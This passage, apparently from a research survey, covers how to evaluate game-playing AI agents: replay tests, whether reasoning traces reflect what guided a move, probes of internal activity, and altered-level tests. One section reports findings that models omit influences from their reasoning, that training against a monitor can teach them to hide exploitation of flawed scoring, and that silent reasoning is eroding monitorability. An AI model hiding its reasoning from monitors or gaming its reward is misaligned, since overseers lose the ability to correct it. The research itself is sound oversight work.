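### Why one replay cannot confirm a diagnosis

To check whether a mistake caused a run to fail, an analyst can go back to that point, correct the mistake and see whether the agent now succeeds. But a success would again have two possible explanations, because the agent might have succeeded on another attempt without the correction.

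Aioanei and colleagues therefore restored the game and the model's conversation at a chosen point, then let the model continue ten times with help and ten times without. Each continuation had the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their second round used four points from plays that had failed after 82,000 to 127,000 tokens on the level. Without help, 19 of 40 continuations completed the level within 50,000 or 60,000 tokens.

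A useless correction, with a success rate of 19 in 40, would therefore seem to work about half the time. Suppose an analyst thinks a correction is equally likely to be useless or to raise the success rate to 85 per cent. One successful replay increases the probability that it helps only from 0.50 to 0.64. The failed run shows where one attempt went wrong but does not establish what the model is unable to do.

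The rate of unaided recovery has to be measured in each setting. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, restarted failed web tasks from the beginning, and simple reruns repaired only 6.9 per cent of 536 failures within three attempts. They configured the model to vary its replies as little as possible, which probably explains part of the difference. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include the comparison in their score, which is the agent's success rate after a proposed repair minus its success rate after its original action.

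The help that Aioanei and colleagues tested most carefully was a short cue about a board the model had missed. The model often plays several actions in one turn and then sees only the final board. On one level of VC33, a bar turned orange and then grey again within one turn. The model left the bar out of its measurements and lost. The cue reported the colour and pointed to the stored board. For LS20 and LF52, the cue was about an earlier animation.

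| Restored point | Completed without cue | Completed with cue |
|---|---|---|
| VC33 level 4, one play | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| VC33 level 4, another play | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| LS20 level 3, two plays | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| LF52 level 2 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DC22 level 4 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| WA30 level 2 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| M0R0 level 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The cue probably helped in VC33, but the researchers had designed it around that failure. In DC22, WA30 and M0R0, the model mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 continuations with the cue and in 9 of 30 without it. It completed the level 14 times in each group, so an agent can evidently repeat a fact without benefiting from it.

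In LS20, completion was somewhat higher with the cue, but the behaviour it was meant to correct did not change. In each group, the model visited the colour tile before trying the goal in 8 of 20 continuations. If the cue helped at all, it did so for some other reason, so the higher completion is not evidence that the diagnosis behind the cue was correct.

The same procedure could help with suspicious successes. An evaluator could restore a game shortly before a required step and count how often the agent takes that step again. If the agent repeats it in nine out of ten continuations, the original step was probably not a fluke, though it could still have come from habit or a misunderstanding of the rule. A step that recurs only once in ten might still have been deliberate, based on an idea the agent rarely has.

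### Notes, summaries and training to check rules

Other kinds of help changed what the model did next without clearly improving its games. In one test, the researchers stopped at a known error and sampled 16 replies. In one level of FT09, a computed note stating the fact the model had missed raised the number of replies that agreed with a successful play from 1 to 8, while general advice to check its work produced no such replies. Over whole games, however, a package of such notes and other aids raised the average score only from 18.84 to 19.19, a difference well within the range of chance even with 975 plays in each group.

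The model did slightly worse with automatic summaries of the game than with no help. In runs of ten games, it completed 43, 42 and 41 levels with summaries and 45 and 45 without them. The summaries took up space in the model's limited memory, so the harness had to cut older parts of the conversation more often.

Finally, the researchers trained the model to check its rules against the game record, using 736 replies that it had rewritten to include such checks. The old and new versions then each played 30 other games once. Among replies that stated a rule in code, the share that also checked it rose from 18 to 82 per cent, but the number of completed levels fell from 141 to 55.

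The median reply also grew from 378 to 1,370 tokens, while each game still had only 48 minutes, so the model may have run short of time. Every training example contained a check, and none showed the model when a check wasn't worth making. The 82 per cent also includes any check that would have given the same result under a rival rule, as walking to the goal with a matching key did.

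## Whether written reasoning shows what guided a move

An agent's log, its reasoning trace and the remarks that date its recognition of a rule are all texts that a model wrote. Suppose that an agent in the key game writes "I'll step right to get the key", steps right and gets the key. A reader who counts this as an intended success is assuming that:

- the record contains enough of the agent's reasoning to show its aim,
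- the agent wrote the relevant passage before it moved, and
- the thinking in that passage helped produce the move.

The record may omit reasoning, which can make an accidental success look planned or a planned one look accidental. The agent might have added, "Actually, the door probably opens when pushed, but right is still the way to the corner." If the harness cuts the text off after the first sentence, the reader never sees this correction and takes the accident for a plan. An agent may also decide on its first turn to fetch the key, then write only "continuing" on its third, when it picks the key up. Without the first turn's reasoning, the pick-up looks accidental.

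A summary of the run can also obscure the order of events by describing an accidental pick-up as "fetched the key and opened the door". Time-stamping every passage prevents most of these mistakes.

Better records can't settle whether the thinking helped produce the move. The agent may write about the key and then step right only because it has a strong tendency to move towards the exit. The sentence comes first and fits the move, but the agent would have made the same move without any interest in the key. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the action. If one internal process leads the model both to write about the key and to go there, the sentence is good evidence of the aim even if it didn't cause the move.

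### What people can report about their thinking

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, by Norman Maier, two cords hung from the ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Many then solved the puzzle within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when he asked how they had got the idea. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions by naming a plausible cause, so they are right mainly when the real cause is plausible.

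Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980, in *Verbal Reports as Data*, that the quality of a report depends on what people have to report and when. People can say what they are attending to while they work, which may slow them down but changes little else. When asked afterwards why they did something, they may have to infer the answer, and much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from such questions. By this standard, Liu and colleagues' recordings of people thinking aloud over puzzle games are good evidence of what a player was looking at or trying to do, but weaker evidence of what gave the player the idea.

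A model can produce the form of a think-aloud report without whatever makes the human version informative, even though it also writes its trace while it works. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 remarks by ten students who had thought aloud while working on chemistry problems. GPT-4.1 received a student's latest remark and had to write the next one. After the remark "Two atoms", it set out a solution to the whole problem.

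The model's remarks followed from the preceding ones much more closely than the students' own did. The gap doubled when the model was also given the problem and the tutor's feedback. GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students, predicting that they would get 69 per cent of their next steps right, or 83 per cent when it had the additional information. They got only about 36 per cent right.

GPT-4.1 was imitating other people, so this experiment does not measure how faithful its own reasoning is. It does show that tidy, confident reasoning can be a matter of style. Borchers and colleagues suspect that the style comes from training on expert-written solutions, which leave out hesitation and wrong turns. A human player who mutters and backtracks may therefore have had as clear a plan as a model that writes in complete sentences. ARC Prize used a special mode to have GPT-5.5 describe how it interpreted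 its games, and this result is a reason to be cautious about those descriptions too.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the action

A more direct way to test whether reasoning matters is to change only the reasoning and see whether the agent acts differently. An early example concerns ReAct, a 2022 method whose prompt contains worked examples that alternate between thoughts and actions. A typical thought is that the agent has found a spray bottle and needs to take it next. The model continues this pattern on a new task.

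Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, replaced the thoughts in the examples with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They tested this on AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Tasks | No thoughts in examples | Real thoughts | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
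| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 134 | 44.0 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 60 | – | 23.3 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 60 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 30.0 |

Three of the five models did slightly better with the placebo than with real thoughts, though the difference for GPT-4 was only about 22 successes against 14 or 16. Claude Opus fell from 34 successes to 18, which is hard to attribute to chance. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the placebo again did about as well as real thoughts. But no model completed more than 8 per cent of those tasks under any condition, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

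The examples' resemblance to the task mattered far more in AlfWorld. When both examples came from a different type of household task, every model's success rate fell below 7 per cent. These models seem to have copied the examples more than they followed the thoughts. After GPT-3.5 Instruct wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 40 per cent of the time.

The models are now old and were not trained to reason at length before acting. The experiment also changed the thoughts in the examples, not the thoughts an agent wrote before a particular move. It shows that an agent can complete a task without useful written reasoning, but it can't show whether a given thought guided a given action.

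*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) comes much closer to that question. Its agents manage three log files and a report in a small simulated file system. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file and leave the report locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background process switches the lock on one file. The process announces which file it switched, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the starting state and everything that has happened since, all of which stays in its prompt.

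The two open-weight models in the study, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can run with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, 22.8 per cent of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. Reasoning lowered the rate to between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent, depending on how much earlier reasoning the harness kept. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2 per cent to between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent.

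Reasoning might have helped only because it gave the models more time to compute. To check this, Mouseli and Moayedi saved 400 prompts per model from the middle of runs and inserted different texts before the next command. The table shows how many of the resulting attempts involved a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 40 |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 47 | 40 |
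| Reasoning from another episode | 82 | 40 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 | 16 |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 6 | 4 |

Each percentage comes from between 25 and 128 attempts, so small differences mean little, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is clear. Dots did not help, so the content of the reasoning must have mattered. Even a correct table was a poor substitute, which suggests that the reasoning both supplied facts about the locks and connected them to a decision.

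The most useful test for interpreting reasoning traces used pairs of histories that were identical except that a certain file started out locked in one and unlocked in the other. Each model reasoned about both histories, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning. With the reasoning for the locked version, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the reasoning for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. These counts almost match how often the models moved the file when it was unlocked. The equivalent test in the key game would be to give an agent the reasoning it had written for a level with the key somewhere else and check whether it walks to the wrong place.

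When the researchers edited only the sentences about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The models apparently followed the plan at the end of the reasoning, even when it no longer fitted the facts stated at the start. This matters for separating intended successes that rest on a false account from those that rest on an adequate one. If an agent writes "the door needs a key, so I'll step right and get it", the plan to get the key may well have guided the step, but it is less certain that the belief about the door did. That belief could still have led the model to write the plan, and editing the finished text can't rule this out.

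How closely the action follows the reasoning also depends on the model. In another set of pairs, the lock had switched once since the start, so the model had to update what it had read. Swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. The swap made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 without it. A faithfulness result from one model or one kind of decision may therefore not hold for another.

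### How long a written plan stays relevant

A plan that an agent writes in the first turn may no longer guide its move in the third. In the file-system task, reasoning again before each command lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of violations by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping the reasoning from earlier turns lowered it by only another 0.5 points. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in runs of sixteen turns, where the rate fell from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

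This doesn't contradict OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept its reasoning. The file-system agents could always reread everything that had happened, whereas the old ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded early moves as well as reasoning. ARC-AGI-3's games are also much longer, and an agent has to discover their rules instead of reading them in the prompt.

Outdated notes can also cause errors. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at cases in which a model had correctly written that a file was unlocked and the background process then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its note was still in the prompt, but in only 10 when the note was absent. With fresh reasoning and the note, it did so in 21. In a rerun, numbering the announcements cut the errors from 26 to 13, so many of the remaining errors seem to have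 come from confusing one switch with another.

A recent statement of an aim is better evidence of what guided a move than an old one. If the agent wrote "get the key" on its first turn and "the key is one cell to the right" just before its third move, the later sentence deserves more weight in explaining that move. An early plan can still show that the agent looked ahead, but the evaluator has to check that the agent had not abandoned it.

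### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A written reasoning trace can guide an action and still omit something that influenced it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that bias in a prompt could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its explanation. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it.

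*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by an Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen, tested models trained to reason before they answer. A hint in the question could change a model's answer even though the model did not mention the hint in its reasoning, much as people in Maier's experiment did not mention the swinging cord. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites this work as a reason why improving the reader of a trace is not enough, because the trace may lack the relevant information.

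In the key game, an agent that remembers the rule from a walkthrough may go straight for the key and write that the shape beside the door looks like a lock. A reader would wrongly conclude that the agent had worked out the rule from the board. The trace would state the agent's aim correctly but omit that the idea came from the walkthrough. Hint experiments are direct evidence of this kind of omission, but they don't show that a plan the model did write had no effect.

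Training can make omissions more common. According to *Learning to Be Monitored*, training a model to satisfy a monitor that reads its reasoning can encourage it to hide that it is exploiting flaws in its scoring. Evaluators who want informative traces should therefore avoid rewarding agents for reasoning that looks well planned, because the agents may learn to write plausible plans regardless of what they do next.

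By late 2026, the larger concern was that models could do more without writing anything down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study done at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architectural changes have the same effect, and further training can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and urges all leading laboratories to publish such figures.

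The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has found a similar trend in models from outside the institute. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on its findings, describes models that solve increasingly hard problems without written working. The institute's paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

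A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning and use it, but it has less need to, especially for easy moves. The small Qwen models needed their written reasoning to keep track of four locks. A frontier model could probably choose the third move of the key game without writing any reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning effort set to "none" suggests that it could manage much harder moves. So although swapping the reasoning had a strong effect in small models, the same swap might not redirect a stronger model.

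### Reading a model's internal activity

If the text leaves something out, researchers with access to the model's parameters can look for it in the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it reads and writes. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) did this with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each against five kinds of opponent with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's previous move. The prompt did not identify the opponent.

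To track how the model's belief and choice developed, the researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence, asked it either who its opponent was or what it would do, and read the probability of each answer from its output. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model identified the strategy in 2 per cent of rounds before reasoning and in 88 per cent afterwards. Its probability of defecting, which was the best action, rose from 0.27 to 0.83.

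For each kind of opponent, changes in the model's belief also predicted later changes in its choice better than changes in its choice predicted later changes in its belief. The belief typically settled between 29 and 88 per cent of the way through the reasoning, depending on the opponent, while the choice settled only at about 98 per cent. This suggests that this model did not choose its move first and then write a justification. In at least some cases, deleting a single sentence also changed what the model was likely to write later.

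Reasoning did not always help. Against the opponent that copied the model's moves, the probability of the best action fell from 0.71 to 0.35. In almost 95 per cent of the rounds in which the model ended by misidentifying its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier.

The model often succeeded against the opponent that played at random despite misidentifying it. By the end of its reasoning, the model had identified this opponent in only 26 per cent of rounds, yet it gave the best action a probability of 0.87. Defecting was a safe choice under any belief about the opponent. Unlike a score, the belief readings distinguish rounds in which the model misidentified its opponent from rounds in which it identified it correctly.

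To look for concepts that the model never wrote down, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words the activity in a given layer makes the model more likely to write. In one round, "exploit" appeared among these words 605 tokens before the model first wrote it. In 74 per cent of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the lens readings but nowhere in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about punishment in 71 per cent of rounds. If an agent in the key game wrote only "right" before its third move, but the lens found "key" in its activity, that would be a reason to doubt that the pick-up was an accident.

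Finding words about exploitation in a model's activity would not prove that they guided its move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded the top 20 words at every point in long passages, which gives a word many chances to appear. Words about exploitation were almost twice as common against a random opponent as against one that always defected, so they do not seem to be just noise. But a model that reads about payoffs and betrayal could have such words in its activity without using them to decide. The researchers did not test whether removing any of these concepts changed the model's choices, and they leave that to future work.

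The file-system study shows why such a test is necessary. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were on files that its prompt had last described as locked and that had not switched since. Yet in tests on saved prompts, it answered almost perfectly when asked whether such files were locked. Mouseli and Moayedi then copied internal activity from one version of a history into the other. The activity that changed the model's answer about a lock was mostly at the words of the question, while the activity that changed its action was mostly at the earlier history. A model's answer about what it believes may therefore come from a different process than its choice of move. The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a model in a grid world raise the same doubt.

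Evaluators should treat a decoded belief like unspoken reasoning. It may show that the agent had the key in mind, but they still have to find out whether that is why the agent moved.

### Predictions, explanations and silence

Reasoning can be incomplete or have little to do with the action, but it does not follow that all written evidence is equally weak. Suppose an evaluator finds a specific prediction before 60 per cent of intended pick-ups, such as "one step right and I'll be holding the key". Suppose the same kind of prediction comes before 5 per cent of accidental ones, because agents occasionally write down a plan and then move for another reason. If the evaluator starts out undecided, finding such a prediction raises the probability that the pick-up was intended to

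0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92.

An explanation given after the move is much weaker evidence of intent than one given before it. The next observation shows that the player holds the key, so an agent that picked it up by accident can often explain what happened. If agents explain 90 per cent of intended pick-ups and 60 per cent of accidental ones correctly, a correct explanation raises the probability of intent only from 0.50 to 0.60.

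With these figures, a pick-up with no recorded prediction has a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 0.70, of being an accident. But suppose the record contains only a third of the predictions that agents make, because the rest are hidden, trimmed or never written down. Predictions then appear before 20 per cent of intended pick-ups and 1.7 per cent of accidental ones. A recorded prediction is still as strong evidence of intent as before, since the ratio is still 12 to 1. When no prediction appears, however, the probability of an accident is only 0.983 / (0.983 + 0.80), or about 0.55, which is close to even.

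These numbers are invented, and real omissions are rarely so evenly distributed. For example, a summary may keep the plan that worked and drop the one that failed. A prediction is also weaker evidence of intent if it is vague, as with subtasks, or if agents often write such predictions without acting on them. If an agent writes "get the key" whenever it sees a key, predictions might come before 30 per cent of accidental pick-ups, and finding a prediction would raise the probability of intent only to 0.67.

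Calling a success accidental therefore requires stronger evidence than the agent's failure to mention the aim in its reasoning. For example, an agent that writes "the yellow shape is decoration, I'm going to the corner" just before it steps onto the key has stated an aim that doesn't involve the key. Surprise afterwards is also useful evidence, as when DeepSeek V3.2 suggested a reason for its win only after winning.

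## Tests with new levels, altered games and questions

An evaluator who doubts an agent's written reasoning can change the game and watch what the agent does. The planned and accidental runs of the key game consist of the same moves, so the evaluator has to build a level in which an agent that planned its success would move differently from one that succeeded by accident. The second level of ka59 happened to be such a test, because Opus 4.7's teleport theory stopped working there. An evaluator who designs a test on purpose can target it better by deciding in advance which explanations it has to separate.

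### Monkeys and a harmless trap

Psychologists have used such tests on animals for decades, because animals can't say what they were thinking. Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave four monkeys a tube with food inside. The monkeys already knew how to push food out of a tube with a stick, but this tube had a hole in the middle with a small trap below. If a monkey put the stick into the wrong end, it pushed the food into the trap. Over 140 trials each, three monkeys did no better than chance. The fourth, Rb, got the food in 95 per cent of its last 60 trials.

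Rb may have understood that food falls through holes, or it may have learned to put the stick in at the end farther from the food. With the hole in the middle, both lead to the same choice. Visalberghi and Limongelli therefore turned the tube upside down, so that the trap sat above the food and could not catch it, but Rb still avoided the trap. They also tried a tube with the hole off centre, where choosing the farther end pushed the food into the trap. Rb succeeded in only 20 per cent of these trials, and they concluded that it was following a rule about distance.

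The off-centre hole is a much better test than the harmless trap. Avoiding a harmless trap has no drawback, so a monkey that understood traps might still do it, as people do. In a later experiment, ten students pushed sweets out of similar tubes. When the trap was harmless and the sweet was nearer one end, they put the stick in at the end farther from it on 36 of 40 trials, as Rb would have done. When the sweet was in the centre, they chose each end equally often, so they were probably keeping the push short. They also avoided every working trap they could. In a related task on paper, 19 people chose between two rakes for pulling in a reward, and 15 or 16 of them, depending on the layout, avoided the side with a harmless hole. Most explained that the other side was safer.

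Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, also point out that turning the tube over changes how the trap looks as well as what it does, so an animal that stops avoiding the trap may see a new problem. They kept the trap's appearance and removed only the hole. All eight apes had solved an earlier version of the task, and before the test they could pull food out of the new tube with their fingers and find out that nothing fell. By this measure, four of the eight had been responding to the hole itself. The other four may have relied on the trap's position or appearance, or kept up a harmless habit.

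A good change to a game should likewise make the suspected shortcut costly while leaving the rest of the level as it was.

### A key that opens nothing

The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues includes close relatives of the key game. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, sees the whole grid. The prompt gives it the symbols for the key and the locked door, the rule that it must pick up the key before it can open the door, and an instruction to take as few steps as possible. The study therefore tests whether the agent applies a rule it has been given, not whether it can discover one. Each row of the table covers about 100 runs.

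| Level | Runs in which the agent took the key (%) | Runs in which it reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| There is a key but no door | 17.0 | 98.9 |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 67.3 | 71.4 |
| The same two routes without a key | – | 75.5 |

The most informative result is that the agent took the key 83 percentage points less often in the level without a door than in the locked level. An agent that collects keys out of habit would take the key about as often in both, so most of this agent's pick-ups in the locked level probably depended on the door. Its route to the key was also direct, with 98.6 per cent of its moves optimal.

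The useless key still influenced the agent somewhat. In the level without a door, 75 per cent of the agent's few wasted moves took it closer to the key, whereas on an open grid up to half of all possible moves would do so. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association.

The figure of 67.3 per cent is harder to interpret. An agent with no preference would take the route with the key about half the time, so the agent seems biased towards that route. But both routes are equally short, so taking the key adds no more steps than avoiding a harmless trap does. The matched level without a key could show how often the agent chooses that route anyway, but the paper doesn't report this. It reports that the cells visited with and without the key overlapped by 66 per cent on average.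 Two runs of the same level might differ just as much, since there are two good routes. The slightly lower success rate with the key is well within what chance would produce in samples of this size.

The team also checked whether changing a grid is enough to worsen the agent's performance. They mirrored grids, rotated them, exchanged rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the length of the shortest route and the density of walls, and none reliably affected performance across 300 pairs of grids. Such changes make a useful baseline because if an agent succeeds on a mirrored level but fails when the key moves, novelty alone is unlikely to be the reason.

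Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's plans from its activity, as they had done with maps of the grid. They trained a small network to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right in 41.5 per cent of cases using activity from just before the model reasoned, and in 66.5 per cent using activity from just afterwards. Random guessing would get 25 per cent. The activity before reasoning was better for predicting the first five moves together, with all five right in 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. However, guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction, and the network could learn this without decoding any plan.

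The decoded maps changed in a similar way, with the share of correct cells falling from about 75 per cent before reasoning to about 60 per cent afterwards. The researchers think the model's activity shifts from representing where things are towards what to do next.

Altering one layer of the model at a time never changed its move in 456 attempts, but altering all layers at once did when the change was made at the part of the prompt describing the grid or just before the answer. This is only limited evidence, because replacing all the activity that represents a grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. The team did all the decoding in levels without keys or doors. Nobody has yet checked whether a plan to visit the key is present at the first move of the locked level and absent when there is no door.

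### Questions after the game

An evaluator can also test what an agent knows by asking it questions. For *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 30 text-adventure worlds with 3 to 20 rooms, where some doors and containers are locked and some keys are useless. The agent first carries out a set of tasks chosen to lead it, by the end, to every reachable room and object, and then it takes a quiz.

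A program writes the questions from the facts that define the world. If the apple is in the kitchen, for example, the program can write "Where is the apple?" or "Is the apple in the kitchen?" Other questions are about which rooms are connected, the direction from one room to another, which key fits a lock and whether a box is locked.

The correct answer also depends on what the agent did. Each question specifies the minimum experience needed to answer it, such as having entered the kitchen. If the agent never went there, the correct answer is "non-answerable". The program has access to both the world's state and the agent's history, so it can mark all 1,967 questions without a human or model judge.

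| Model | Tasks completed (%) | All quiz questions correct (%) | Key-and-lock questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 49.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 52.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 |

The model that completed the most tasks scored lowest on the quiz, and the one that completed the fewest scored highest. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the quiz probably helps poor players. An agent that fails early sees less of the game world, so "non-answerable" is the correct answer to more of its questions, and its prompt includes an instruction to give that answer when it can't tell. Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that models often earned credit this way on questions about directions and connections. Qwen3-32B's score may therefore overstate its knowledge of the game world.

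Results for a single model show a similar pattern. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest worlds and far fewer in the largest, while its quiz score changed much less. Credit for unanswerable questions may also have raised its score in the large worlds. Still, an agent could plausibly know where a key is and what it opens but fail at a long task. The reverse is also common, since GPT-5.1 completed two-thirds of its tasks but got fewer than half of the key-and-lock questions right.

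### Missing understanding or missing memory

An agent may answer a question about a key wrongly because it never understood what the key was for, or because it no longer has the evidence. The quiz questions are about the world as it was at the start, which makes this problem worse, since an agent that has unlocked a door must remember that it used to be locked.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested the three open-weight models with their full history in the prompt, and again with memory systems that store and retrieve extracts from it. With one of these systems, Mem0, GLM-4.6's score on key-and-lock questions fell from 38.2 to 24.7 per cent. The underlying model was the same, so details lost by the memory system probably explain much of the drop. But the agent also completed only 39.3 per cent of its tasks with Mem0, so it had different experiences to remember.

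For a cleaner comparison, the evaluator could question two copies of the agent about a single finished run, one with the full record and the other with only the extracts. If only the copy with the full record answers correctly, the problem is memory. If both fail, the evaluator can quote the relevant observations and ask again, in case the agent overlooked them in a long record. An agent that still can't say what the door needs has probably not understood it.

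The researchers conclude that too little exploration is a bigger obstacle than memory. All four models did worst on hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which an agent learns only by trying to open it. Too little exploration can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did badly on questions about properties they had never investigated. They guessed when they should have admitted that they didn't know.

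### Familiar rules under unfamiliar names

An agent may know what keys do before it sees the game, and an evaluator can reduce this advantage by changing the names. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language. In one task, the models had to work out the state of a game after a given sequence of five moves. The researchers then replaced the names in the rules with random strings, numbered placeholders such as "term1", or unrelated words such as "chair", without changing the logic. The table shows how often the models got the final state exactly right.

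| Model | Original names (%) | Random strings (%) | Placeholders (%) | Unrelated words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-OSS 120B. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings than with the original names on a measure that gives partial credit. GPT-OSS 120B lost about four-fifths of its correct answers with random strings or placeholders, and nearly all of them with unrelated words. The names also mattered more in longer sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's disadvantage with placeholders grew from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten.

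Disguising the names can make a game harder even for a player who works strictly from the rules. Placeholders look alike and are easy to mix up, and a word like "chair" brings associations of its own. So not all of the decline shows that the models had relied on what the names meant.

A flaw in one of the games provides more direct evidence. The description of a farming game lacked two rules that common sense would suggest, under which a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the missing rules. Yet when the models simulated the game, they acted as though those rules were there. An agent that answers a question correctly may therefore not use the same knowledge when it plays.

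An evaluator could build this conflict into the key game by stating that the door opens only for a player with empty hands. An agent that follows the stated rule leaves the key alone, while one that relies on the usual meaning of "key" picks it up and gets stuck. Like the farming game, this would test whether the agent can apply a rule, not whether it can discover one.

### Exploring without a goal

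Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, separate discovering the rules from using them. In each of 43 small grid worlds, a player explores for as long as it likes, with no goal and no reward, and can reset the world at any time. It knows what kind of test will follow but not the details. There are three kinds:

- The player watches a recording with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
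- The player acts in a world where one rule changes at some point, and has to report when.
- The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.

While exploring, the player can't win by luck and then stop investigating. The rule-change test would suit the key game well. After free exploration, the evaluator could at some point make the door open for everyone. A player that thinks doors always open when pushed would have no reason to report a change.

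The study tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better on all three kinds of test. However, the comparison favored them, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had only one attempt. All five models are also well behind current ones.

The records of how players explored are more useful than the scores. People used the reset button in all 43 worlds, while Claude 4 Sonnet never used it in 31 of them. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people reset to check whether an effect would happen again, but note that only an experiment could establish this.

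During the tests, some models also noted in their reasoning that what they saw contradicted a rule they had learned, but used the rule anyway. A score would misrepresent this kind of failure, because the models had learned something about the original world and failed to revise it, which is different from never having learned it.

### A design for the key game

These methods can be combined to find out what an agent aimed at and understood in the key game. The evaluator should move the player's starting position rather than the key, because every cell in the original room lies on some shortest route from the bottom-left corner to the top-right one. If the player starts in the bottom-right corner, the only shortest route to the door is straight up the right-hand side, and fetching the key, which stays in the second column, adds four moves.

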